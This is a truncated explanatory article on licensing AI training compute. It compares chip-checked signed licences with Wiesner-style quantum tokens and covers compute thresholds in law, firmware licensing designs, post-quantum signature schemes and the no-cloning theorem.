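# Quantum tokens and signed credentials as licences for AI training compute

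## What a compute licence must do

A compute licence is a credential that permits its holder to carry out a stated amount of computation, such as one day's work on one AI chip. Researchers have proposed that governments use such licences to control the largest AI training runs. In their designs, the licence is a digitally signed file that the chip checks before it runs. A quantum token is another kind of credential. It is a quantum state that an authority issues and that nobody can copy, because the laws of quantum mechanics make copying it impossible. The physicist Stephen Wiesner devised the first quantum token as a banknote.

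Nobody seems to have published a proposal to use quantum tokens as compute licences, so judging whether they would be more secure than signed files means combining work on chip licensing with work on quantum money. A licensing system has five parts: the credential itself, an issuer that creates licences, a verifier that accepts or rejects them, a meter that counts what the chip does, and a record of which licences have been spent. A better credential improves the system only where the credential was the weak part.

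### Why governments count computation

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its numerical parameters using large amounts of data. The usual unit for this computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (roughly, one addition or multiplication). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why regulators would start with compute. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them and send them abroad, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. The supply of advanced chips also depends on very few companies: TSMC fabricates them, Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML and a few others supply the manufacturing equipment. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would barely affect the rest of computing.

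Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that computation is detectable, because big training runs draw a lot of power; excludable, because governments can restrict access to chips; and quantifiable. A licence depends on the last property, which is also the most open to dispute because FLOP are only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get the same capability from less computation, and Ansari counts this among the main threats to hardware-level governance, along with training spread over many sites.

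### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, according to *Article 51* as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. The developer may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). These rules have applied since August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

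California and New York chose a figure ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which train an existing model further. New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition almost word for word.

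Fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade, which means a tenfold rise in about twenty months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the European threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would pass it within months. The Commission can amend the threshold, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at $10^{25}$.

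None of these three laws requires anyone to obtain a licence to compute. In the EU, crossing the threshold changes which duties a developer has. California requires developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, and to report serious incidents. New York comes closest to requiring a permit. From 1 January 2027, a large developer (one with annual revenue above 500 million dollars) may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. It does not have to mention an amount of computation, and the bill gives the regulator no explicit power to refuse a statement. The penalty for operating without a statement is 1,000 dollars a day, plus any costs owed.

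Federal policy is less clear. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for a "voluntary framework" under which developers share advanced models with the government for review. An analysis on the legal site Just Security notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without a statute. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, thinks the practice has become licensing anyway, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot determine whether it is voluntary in practice. Even if the critics are right, the government is licensing models, and nobody has described a rule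 requiring developers to get permission for the computation itself.

Compute licences remain a proposal. O'Gara and colleagues say governments might adopt them if the risks came to warrant it, or for dealing with less trusted parties. One practical condition already seems to be met, which is that a developer can apply before the training run starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the AI Act's recitals, developers are expected to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training on this scale takes a lot of planning.

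Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check on whether a figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every run. California's legislature seems to have recognised this problem. It has told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending changes to the definitions, whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under them. A licence that the hardware enforces would go much further, because the chip would not run without it.

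### A training run to reason with

Suppose a developer plans a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the point at which the state laws begin to bite, on 20,000 chips. Assume that each chip sustains $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. (Real chips vary, and so does the share of their peak speed that a developer gets out of them.) The run then takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{20{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 58\ \text{days}.$$

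A chip performs $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in a day. If the issuer grants one licence per chip per day, the run needs about 1.16 million licences, with 20,000 issued each morning. The run would pass the European threshold on the sixth day.

Adding chips shortens the run but does not change the total. With 100,000 chips, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as typical at the frontier, the run takes under twelve days and still uses 1.16 million chip-days. That makes the chip-day a convenient unit for licensing. But the statutes count the total computation that went into one model, and a chip-day licence is not tied to a particular model, so someone would still have to work out which licences belonged to which model.

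### Five ways to cheat

A developer who wants to do this run without 1.16 million honestly granted licences has several options, and they call for quite different defences.

The crudest attack is forgery, which means making a licence that passes the check although the issuer never issued it. This includes stealing the issuer's secret key and using it to produce licences at will, which is probably more likely than forging one without the key.

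In double use, the developer reuses genuine licences. It obtains 20,000 for the first day and gets them accepted again on each of the next 57 days, so the issuer has approved less than 2% of the computation that takes place. If the licences work on any chip, the developer needs only one, which it can present 1.16 million times.

Theft means using a genuine, unspent licence that belongs to somebody else. Total computation stays within what the issuer approved, and each licence is still spent only once, but the wrong party does the computing. This is a minor problem for an issuer who cares mainly about the total, but it defeats the purpose of a licence meant to keep a particular group from doing large training runs.

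Licences also cannot limit computation that nobody counts. If a meter registers only half of what a chip does, licences for $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP are enough for a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. A chip with no working verifier can run without a licence, so even a perfect credential would not constrain a building full of such chips. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research and development.

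Finally, the issuer may be dishonest. An authority that favours one company, or a government that licenses its own laboratories under a treaty, can create as many extra licences as it likes. Each one is genuine and passes every check, so a verifier cannot tell that too many were issued.

### Signed files are hard to forge and easy to copy

Digital signatures are a good defence against forgery. The issuer generates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The issuer then uses the secret key to compute a string, called the signature, from a message such as "chip 4471 may run on 3 March". Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and the check fails if someone changes the date to 4 March. Cryptographers require that an attacker who has collected valid signatures on as many messages of their choice as they like still has no feasible way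 to produce a valid signature on a new one.

The word "feasible" is in that definition because the security rests on the belief that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the ones behind today's most common signatures. Post-quantum signatures rest on other problems, which cryptographers believe would be too hard even for such a machine. They are still not unconditionally secure, meaning secure against an attacker with any amount of computing power.

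A signature does not prevent copying. The check is a calculation on the bits of the file, and a copy has the same bits, so it passes whenever the original would, however many times it is presented. No stronger signature can change this, so a classical system needs something outside the signature to stop double use. The issuer can keep a redemption list of spent licences, which verifiers must then be able to consult. Or the licence can name the one chip and the one day for which it is valid, as in the example message. Copies are then useless on other chips, and the named chip only has to keep track of its own use. A bearer licence names no chip and works for whoever holds it, so it depends entirely on the redemption list.

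Quantum tokens look attractive here because a bearer licence might need no list if nobody could duplicate it.

### Qubits and the no-cloning theorem

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physicists write its state as

$$\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle, \qquad |\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are complex numbers. The polarisation of a single photon is a standard example, with $|0\rangle$ for horizontal and $|1\rangle$ for vertical. The two diagonal polarisations are then equal mixtures, or superpositions, of those:

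$$|+\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\big), \qquad |-\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle - |1\rangle\big).$$

Nobody can read $\alpha$ and $\beta$ directly. Getting information from a qubit requires measuring it, and each measurement has two possible outcomes. Measuring in the 0/1 basis gives $|0\rangle$ with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and $|1\rangle$ with probability $|\beta|^2$. The qubit is then in whichever state came up, and the original $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lost. Measuring in the diagonal basis similarly gives $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$ and leaves the qubit in that state.

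Suppose a qubit is in one of these four states. Someone who knows its basis can measure in that basis, identify the state with certainty and leave it unchanged. Someone who does not know may pick the wrong basis. Measuring $|+\rangle$ in the 0/1 basis gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the result is useless, and the measurement destroys the $|+\rangle$. The issuer of a quantum token can therefore check it without damaging it, while a stranger who tries to read it will tend to ruin it.

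A machine also cannot perfectly copy the qubit without finding out what it is, because the no-cloning theorem shows that no physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published the theorem in 1982, as did Dennis Dieks independently, and James Park had reached essentially the same result in 1970. The proof takes a few lines and uses only the linearity of quantum mechanics. If a process turns $|0\rangle$ into one output and $|1\rangle$ into another, it turns any superposition of the two into the same superposition of the outputs.

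Suppose, then, that a copying machine exists. It takes the qubit and a blank, and it works on both basis states:

$$|0\rangle|\text{blank}\rangle \to |0\rangle|0\rangle, \qquad |1\rangle|\text{blank}\rangle \to |1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

Feed it $|+\rangle$. Linearity leaves no choice about what comes out:

$$|+\rangle|\text{blank}\rangle \to \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle\big).$$

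Two real copies of $|+\rangle$ would be

$$|+\rangle|+\rangle = \tfrac12\big(|0\rangle|0\rangle + |0\rangle|1\rangle + |1\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle\big).$$

These are different states, and measuring both qubits in the 0/1 basis can tell them apart. The machine's output always gives two matching results, whereas real copies of $|+\rangle$ disagree half the time. A machine that copies $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ must therefore fail on $|+\rangle$. Extra equipment or measurements inside the machine do not help, because one can treat them as parts of a larger quantum system, which is also linear.

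The machine in the proof of the no-cloning theorem copies $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ perfectly, so a token built from those two states alone would be as easy to copy as an ordinary string of bits. The protection comes from using states from more than one basis. The theorem also forbids only perfect copies. Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery showed in 1996 that a machine can turn any qubit into two imperfect copies, each of which passes a test for the original state with probability 5/6. A licence made of one qubit would therefore be close to worthless, and a usable token needs many qubits.

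The no-cloning theorem prevents someone from copying a quantum token only if they don't know its state. The issuer knows the state and can prepare another token, so the theorem doesn't prevent dishonest issuing. It also doesn't prevent theft, because a thief can take a token without copying it. Even with a token that has never been copied, a chip will run for two days on a one-day licence if its meter counts only half of its computation.

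## Signed licences that AI chips check themselves

Anyone can copy a signed file, so a licensing system built on signed files has to make the copies useless. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes how AI chips already on the market might do this. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection. Its owner can obtain licences by email and load them by hand. The Center for a New American Security and RAND had each outlined the idea in a January 2024 report. Petrie worked out the simplest version that seemed likely to work, intending it to help enforce US export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working once its licences ran out.

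The design puts the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. Petrie chose firmware because a manufacturer could quickly update chips it had already sold, whereas new hardware would take years.

### What the chip does with a licence

Petrie's licence is a small file with three fields: one chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's clock, so the licence limits running time and doesn't limit FLOP directly. Petrie's example allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last $5 \times 10^5$ seconds, or just under six days, on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The 58-day training run described earlier would need ten such licences per chip, or 200,000 in all.

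The regulator, as issuer, signs the three fields together. Whenever the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for a licence and makes four checks.

1. The identity number in the licence must match the chip's own.
2. The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The allowance must be a sensible value, which rules out negative numbers, for example.
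4. The signature must match the three fields under the issuer's public key, a copy of which sits in the firmware.

If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no licence and does not compute. If all four pass, it permanently stores the new serial number, then adds the cycles to its allowance. Storing the number first means that a power cut between the two steps loses the owner a licence, rather than letting the owner use the same one again. The allowance falls as the clock ticks, and at zero the chip halts and checks for another licence.

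Switching a chip off therefore destroys whatever remains of its allowance. If the power failed across the whole 20,000-chip site at a random moment, the average chip would lose half a licence, and the site would lose about 58,000 chip-days, or 5% of what the issuer granted for the run. The issuer could replace the lost chip-days, but it would have to trust the developer's account of how many were lost. To keep the remainder through a shutdown, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot.

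### Why a copy gains nothing

Say that chip 4471 holds licence number 12. The developer copies the file onto the other 19,999 chips, and every one of them rejects it, because the identity number is wrong. Editing the number doesn't help, since the signature no longer matches. The developer could instead wait until chip 4471 has used up the licence and load the same file again. But the chip has stored the number 12, and 12 is not higher than 12. (The comparison has to be strict. O'Gara and colleagues, summarising the rule, have the chip reject any number *lower* than the last, which taken literally would let the same licence through again.)

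These two rules cover every chip on which the developer could try the copy, and they replace the issuer's redemption list with a single number stored on each chip.

Binding licences to chips also protects against most theft, since a stolen file is useless without the chip it names. A stolen chip, however, will still run until its loaded licences are used up. Binding makes licences less flexible, because an owner whose chip breaks down cannot move its unused licences to another chip, and nobody can trade them. Licences must also be used in order, since using number 13 makes number 12 unusable.

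Copying this kind of licence already achieves nothing, so using the no-cloning theorem to prevent copying would add no protection. A quantum token would have to help in some other way, most likely with the stored number, which the defence against double use now depends on entirely.

### A counter that cannot go back

If the owner can restore the chip's memory to an earlier state, the chip loses its record of the licences used since then. Signing the record does not solve this, as Petrie points out, because an old record also has a valid signature. The chip needs a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase and that survives a loss of power.

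AI chips often already store a number that can only increase, which they use to block old firmware. Before a chip starts, secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware. But old firmware also has a valid signature, and an owner might prefer a version from before licensing existed. The stored number is the lowest firmware version the chip will accept, so raising it blocks earlier versions. This is called rollback protection. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that its H100 chip has both features, and proposes using the same kind of memory for licence numbers.

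This memory is limited, though. It usually consists of electronic fuses, which a chip can blow but cannot restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. O'Gara and colleagues suggest blowing one fuse for each licence, so a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept 100 licences in its life. Daily licences would last through the 58-day run and run out six weeks later. To cover the roughly three years that O'Gara and colleagues assume an AI chip stays in use, each licence would have to last 11 days. With longer licences, a power failure wastes more of the allowance, and an issuer who wants to stop a chip has to wait longer for its allowance to run out.

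Flash memory, the kind in a USB stick, avoids the shortage, but owners can usually rewrite it. O'Gara and colleagues discuss putting flash inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, with a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. They consider this close to the memory chips already contain, but with stricter security and more frequent writes. It would still be new hardware, so it would lose firmware's advantage of quick deployment.

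### Sending the issuer a fresh question

Petrie also describes a challenge-response variant for chips without secure permanent memory. At start-up, the chip generates a random number and puts it in a request. The owner passes the request to the issuer, who signs it and sends it back. The chip checks that the signature covers the number it generated, then unlocks a fixed amount of computation.

An old approval is useless because it answers an old question. With random numbers of 128 bits, a chip that made one request a day for three years would have about 1,100 old approvals on file, and the chance that any of them fits a new request is about

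$$\frac{1100}{2^{128}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-36}.$$

The chip only has to store its question until the answer arrives, so no data needs to survive a shutdown. The issuer in effect makes each licence for a single occasion, using ordinary signatures. Developers also cannot hoard licences, because the issuer cannot sign an answer before the chip has sent its question.

In exchange, the variant needs a good source of random numbers on the chip and an issuer that is always available. If the issuer's servers go down for a day, chips that restart or use up their licence that day stay idle. The first design can go a long time without contact from the issuer. For a company running an expensive cluster, or a country worried about a foreign regulator, that could matter more than the quality of the counter.

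### Where the design is weak

Petrie lists several weaknesses, none of which involves breaking the signature scheme. An owner might run altered or outdated firmware on the chip, rewrite its memory, or change its identity number. The meter might undercount. The chip might do work without triggering the check on its allowance, or the owner might disable the mechanism that halts the chip. Someone might steal a signing key. Owners might also stockpile licences and keep using them after the issuer stops granting new ones, because Petrie's licences carry no date.

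Stockpiling has fairly simple remedies. Petrie suggests that the issuer send a chip more licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip that it has used its old ones. O'Gara and colleagues would add an expiry date to each licence, which requires a clock that the chip's owner can't slow down.

Petrie is otherwise mainly concerned with whether an attack scales. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so a method that requires an expert, special equipment and some luck for each chip is much less of a threat than one that spreads as software. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only design remains open to physical attack, but argues that such attacks would be expensive and unreliable across thousands of chips. That seems plausible if the attacker is a smuggler, but it is less reassuring if the attacker is a government with a laboratory and a year to work on it. O'Gara and colleagues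 note that much hardware security research concerns devices quite unlike AI chips, such as low-power smart cards. That research also tends to focus on protecting a chip's owner from outsiders, whereas a licensing system treats the owner as the possible attacker.

A single firmware mistake can affect many chips. Petrie compares offline licensing with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia built into some graphics cards in 2021, and argues that licensing is probably simpler because the chip doesn't have to recognise what kind of work it is doing. But in March of that year, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit from one of those models. With licensing, a flawed firmware release signed by the manufacturer would stay usable on every chip whose minimum version number had not yet been raised above that release's.

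### From firmware to silicon

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. Research has since moved towards hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls the newer design significantly more secure. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, and each one stops an essential operation unless it finds an up-to-date licence. An attacker would have to defeat many of these blocks instead of one piece of firmware.

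Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take fewer than 400 million, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. According to Ansari, each block generates its own random numbers and has the issuer's public key built permanently into its circuits, so the newer design appears to have adopted challenge and response. Ansari says a drawback is that the blocks lie exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

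Nobody has yet built AI chips that check their own signed licences. In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari gave a better rating, "near-term", to checks that build on the security features of current commercial chips, but only where the system does not have to resist a determined state. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. A company that started at the end of 2026 would reach that point between 2032 and 2034.

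Policy proposals for offline licensing are more advanced than the engineering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes offline licensing one of the technical supports for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", but acknowledges that mechanisms requiring changes to hardware are not ready to deploy. The closest commercial equivalent is Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences that unlock extra functions in Intel processors. It shows that a chip can check a licence in ordinary business use. However, defeating a compute licence might gain a developer a frontier model, which is a much stronger incentive than some extra processor features.

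### What a forger would have to break

A forger who has not stolen a key could attack either of two signature schemes. The obvious one is the issuer's. The other is the manufacturer's, because in Petrie's first design the issuer's public key sits inside the firmware, so anyone who could forge a firmware signature could replace that key with their own. Strengthening the licence signature alone would leave this route open. (Against theft of the issuer's key, Petrie suggests having several regulators sign each licence.)

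The 2025 design uses ECDSA, a widely used signature based on elliptic curves. At the usual key size, the best known attack with ordinary computers needs around $2^{128}$ steps, far more than they can perform. A large quantum computer could break ECDSA with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. By the time the equipment to store and deliver quantum tokens exists, such computers may also be close, so the fair comparison is between a quantum token and a licence with a post-quantum signature.

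The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, published two standards for such signatures in August 2024. They rest on quite different assumptions.

ML-DSA belongs to the lattice-based family. The signer picks a secret list $s$ of small numbers and a second list $e$ of small errors, and publishes a large random table $A$ together with

$$t = As + e,$$

where all the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number $q$. Without the errors, anyone could recover $s$ by the method for simultaneous equations that schools teach. With them, each step of that method magnifies the errors until they swamp the answer. The best known attacks turn the problem into a search for unusually short steps in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and no one has found a fast way to do that with either kind of computer. To keep keys small, ML-DSA gives $A$ a repeating algebraic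 structure. Its security therefore depends on the further assumption that this structure doesn't help an attacker.

The other standard, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions, which turn any input into a short string. They are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Leslie Lamport showed in 1979 how to sign messages using only hash functions. To sign one bit, the signer first chooses two random strings and publishes the hash of each, then reveals the first string to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed string and compare the result with the published hash, but only the signer knew the string beforehand. A longer message needs a pair of strings for every bit. Each set of strings is safe for only one message, because signing two different messages could let an attacker combine the revealed strings to forge a signature on another. Later schemes use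 one short public key to cover a huge number of these single-use sets.

Hash-based signatures rest on about the weakest assumption that any digital signature can. John Rompel proved in 1990 that digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If every hash function failed because no one-way functions existed, lattice signatures would fail too. A quantum computer speeds up the search for an input that matches a given 256-bit hash, but only from about $2^{256}$ steps to $2^{128}$. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a quantum token could in principle do better than either standard on this point.

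SLH-DSA's cautious design makes its signatures large. The figures below are for the smallest parameter set of each standard, using the compact version of SLH-DSA. The last column gives the total size of the signatures for one licence on each of the 20,000 chips.

| Scheme | Rests on | Public key | Signature | 20,000 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (256-bit) | elliptic curves; falls to a large quantum computer | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 1.3 MB |
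| ML-DSA-44 | structured lattices | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 48 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | hash functions | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 157 MB |

Even 157 megabytes is trivial for a data centre, so an issuer can afford the more cautious choice. It might do better with an older hash-based type, which NIST approved in 2020. Its signatures are smaller, but the signer has to keep track of which one-time keys it has used and never repeat one. That burden puts off many users. An issuer of numbered licences has to keep careful records anyway. (A standard tree of $2^{20}$ one-time keys, about 1.05 million, would fall just short of the 1.16 million chip-day licences for the training run, so the issuer would want a bigger one.)

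The harder problem is replacing a signature scheme after the chips have shipped. A firmware-based verifier can get a new algorithm in an update, provided the signature that protects the update is still secure. Security blocks with ECDSA circuits and a permanent public key cannot change. Ansari notes that, in general, hardware must be replaced when a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete. Designers of such blocks therefore have good reason to use hash-based signatures from the start. The US National Security Agency has recommended them for signing firmware since 2022.

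### HAWK and RSA-896

Two results from 2026 affect how far these assumptions can be trusted. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a further US standard. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

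If halving the strength means halving the number of bits, a key that should take $2^{128}$ steps to break takes only $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. One chip in the example training run performs more FLOP than that in a day. Each step of the attack surely takes many FLOP, but no issuer would accept so small a margin.

The attack does not break ML-DSA, which relies on a different lattice problem. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising a familiar lattice in disguise, and ML-DSA's on the difficulty of recovering a secret hidden by small errors. A faster general method for finding short steps in lattices would weaken both, but a weakness in one need not exist in the other. SLH-DSA uses no lattices and is unaffected. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and other candidates have been broken before. In 2022, Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's earlier competition,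 in a weekend on a laptop.

Still, HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the attack cost less than many research grants. ML-DSA has been examined for longer and more intensively, but almost entirely before AI systems could do this kind of work. That is a reason to put less weight on the absence of known attacks, especially for structured lattices, and it strengthens the case for hash-based signatures in a verifier that nobody can update.

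RSA is an older scheme whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring a large number into primes. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reports that Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, raised it to 862 bits on 3 September 2026, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents to adapt open-source software for idle graphics processors. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of such processors.

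A standard estimate supports Weis and also shows how far the record is from threatening the keys in current use. For a number $N$, the work required by the best known factoring method grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\Big(\big(\tfrac{64}{9}\big)^{1/3} (\ln N)^{1/3} (\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\Big).$$

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit number, the smallest that US federal standards allow for new RSA signatures, is more than ten billion times as hard. The formula is crude, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Faster factoring on ordinary computers also wouldn't help break ECDSA, and faster factoring on any computer wouldn't help break signatures based on lattices or hash functions.

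The RSA record came from running a known attack more efficiently, and longer keys are enough to counter it. A new attack broke HAWK, and no key length reliably protects against new attacks. An issuer can prepare for both kinds of attack by keeping its signature scheme replaceable or, where that isn't possible, by building in the most conservative scheme.

### What Congress and Nvidia have agreed to

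US lawmakers have concentrated on where chips are. The May 2025 text of the Chip Security Act, the bill closest to this subject, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on the chips it covers. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a more flexible version that would accept facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself.

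In the strictest of those options, a server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, and the chip signs the reply to prove which chip it is. In challenge-and-response licensing, by contrast, the issuer signs and the chip checks the signature. Both methods need each chip to have an identity that its owner cannot transfer to another chip, so a law that led to signed location replies would put one component of a licensing system into widespread use. The law would not give anyone the power to withhold permission to compute, and a company that chose inspections instead might add nothing to its chips.

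The bill's prospects improved sharply in December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 9 December the House had put the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills into its final version of the annual defence bill. Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but had not yet done so.

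In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that they could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America's report on the interview, Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

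Nvidia's public conduct now fits Foster's version better. On 30 November the company made its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the Commerce Department uses its records in audits. O'Gara and colleagues attribute about as many chips to one frontier developer. Bloomberg's reporters described the wider programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

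Proving a chip's location is a much smaller concession than letting a regulator stop the chip. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that the company's chips do not and should not contain kill switches. A licence that halts the chip when it expires is effectively a kill switch, and the November programme, as Stanciuc describes it, includes no such mechanism.

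## Wiesner's quantum money and the bank that checks it

A chip-bound licence makes copies useless, but only while the chip keeps a reliable count of the licences it has used. Wiesner's banknote points to a way of doing without the count, since nobody can make a second note to spend. Wiesner, in *Conjugate Coding*, described it in the late 1960s as a graduate student, but the paper appeared only in 1983. (Physicists often tell how journal after journal rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stephen Wiesner (1942-2021)*, passes on a correction from the cryptographer Gilles Brassard: one journal turned it down, and Wiesner shelved it.)

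### How the bank makes and checks a note

A note consists of a printed serial number and $n$ qubits. To make one, the bank draws two random bits for each qubit. The first bit selects the basis, either 0/1 or diagonal, and the second selects one of the two states in that basis. Each qubit is therefore equally likely to be $|0\rangle$, $|1\rangle$, $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$. The bank records both bits for every qubit in a secret table, next to the serial number. Wiesner imagined copies of this table "at the mint and perhaps at a number of branch banks".

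When someone brings the note back, the bank looks up the serial number, measures each qubit in its recorded basis and accepts the note if every result matches the table. With perfect equipment a genuine note always passes, and the check leaves it undamaged.

Nobody can check a note without the table. As Shmueli (2025) explains in *Quantum money 1*, a qubit drawn at random from the four states gives exactly the same odds under any measurement as one drawn at random from $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. A genuine note therefore looks the same as a row of random bits to anyone who lacks the table.

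### A note with four qubits

Suppose that the bank issues note number 52 with the qubits

$$|1\rangle\ |+\rangle\ |-\rangle\ |0\rangle.$$

A counterfeiter gets hold of the note and wants two notes that both pass the bank's check. Not knowing the bases, the counterfeiter measures all four qubits in the 0/1 basis. The first must give 1 and the fourth must give 0. The second and third give random results, say 0 and 1. The counterfeiter then prepares two notes numbered 52, each with the qubits $|1\rangle|0\rangle|1\rangle|0\rangle$, and hands them in separately.

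The first and fourth qubits pass on both notes. The second qubit is now $|0\rangle$. The bank measures it in the diagonal basis and gets the required $|+\rangle$ half the time, so it passes on both notes with probability 1/4. The same goes for the third qubit, so the fraud succeeds with probability 1/16.

For a note chosen at random, the counterfeiter guesses each basis correctly half the time and then copies that qubit perfectly. With the wrong basis, both copies pass a quarter of the time. The success rate per qubit is

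$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac58,$$

or about 15% for a note of four qubits. Measuring in a basis halfway between the two doesn't help. Every result is then somewhat unreliable, instead of half of them being worthless, and the rate is 5/8 again.

Wiesner calculated the chance that a single forged note passes. For a counterfeiter who measures at random, that chance is 3/4 per qubit, or 0.3% for the twenty-qubit note in the paper. Using a licence twice is slightly different because it requires two tokens that both pass.

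### The best possible copying machine

For some forty years nobody published a rigorous limit on this kind of fraud. In October 2011 Aaronson (2011), in *Rigorous security proof for Wiesner's quantum money?*, put the problem to an online forum and guessed that 5/8 was the best rate. The replies showed that a counterfeiter can do better by never measuring the note at all. The best machine takes in a qubit in state $A$ and gives out two qubits. If $B$ is the other state in the same basis, the output is

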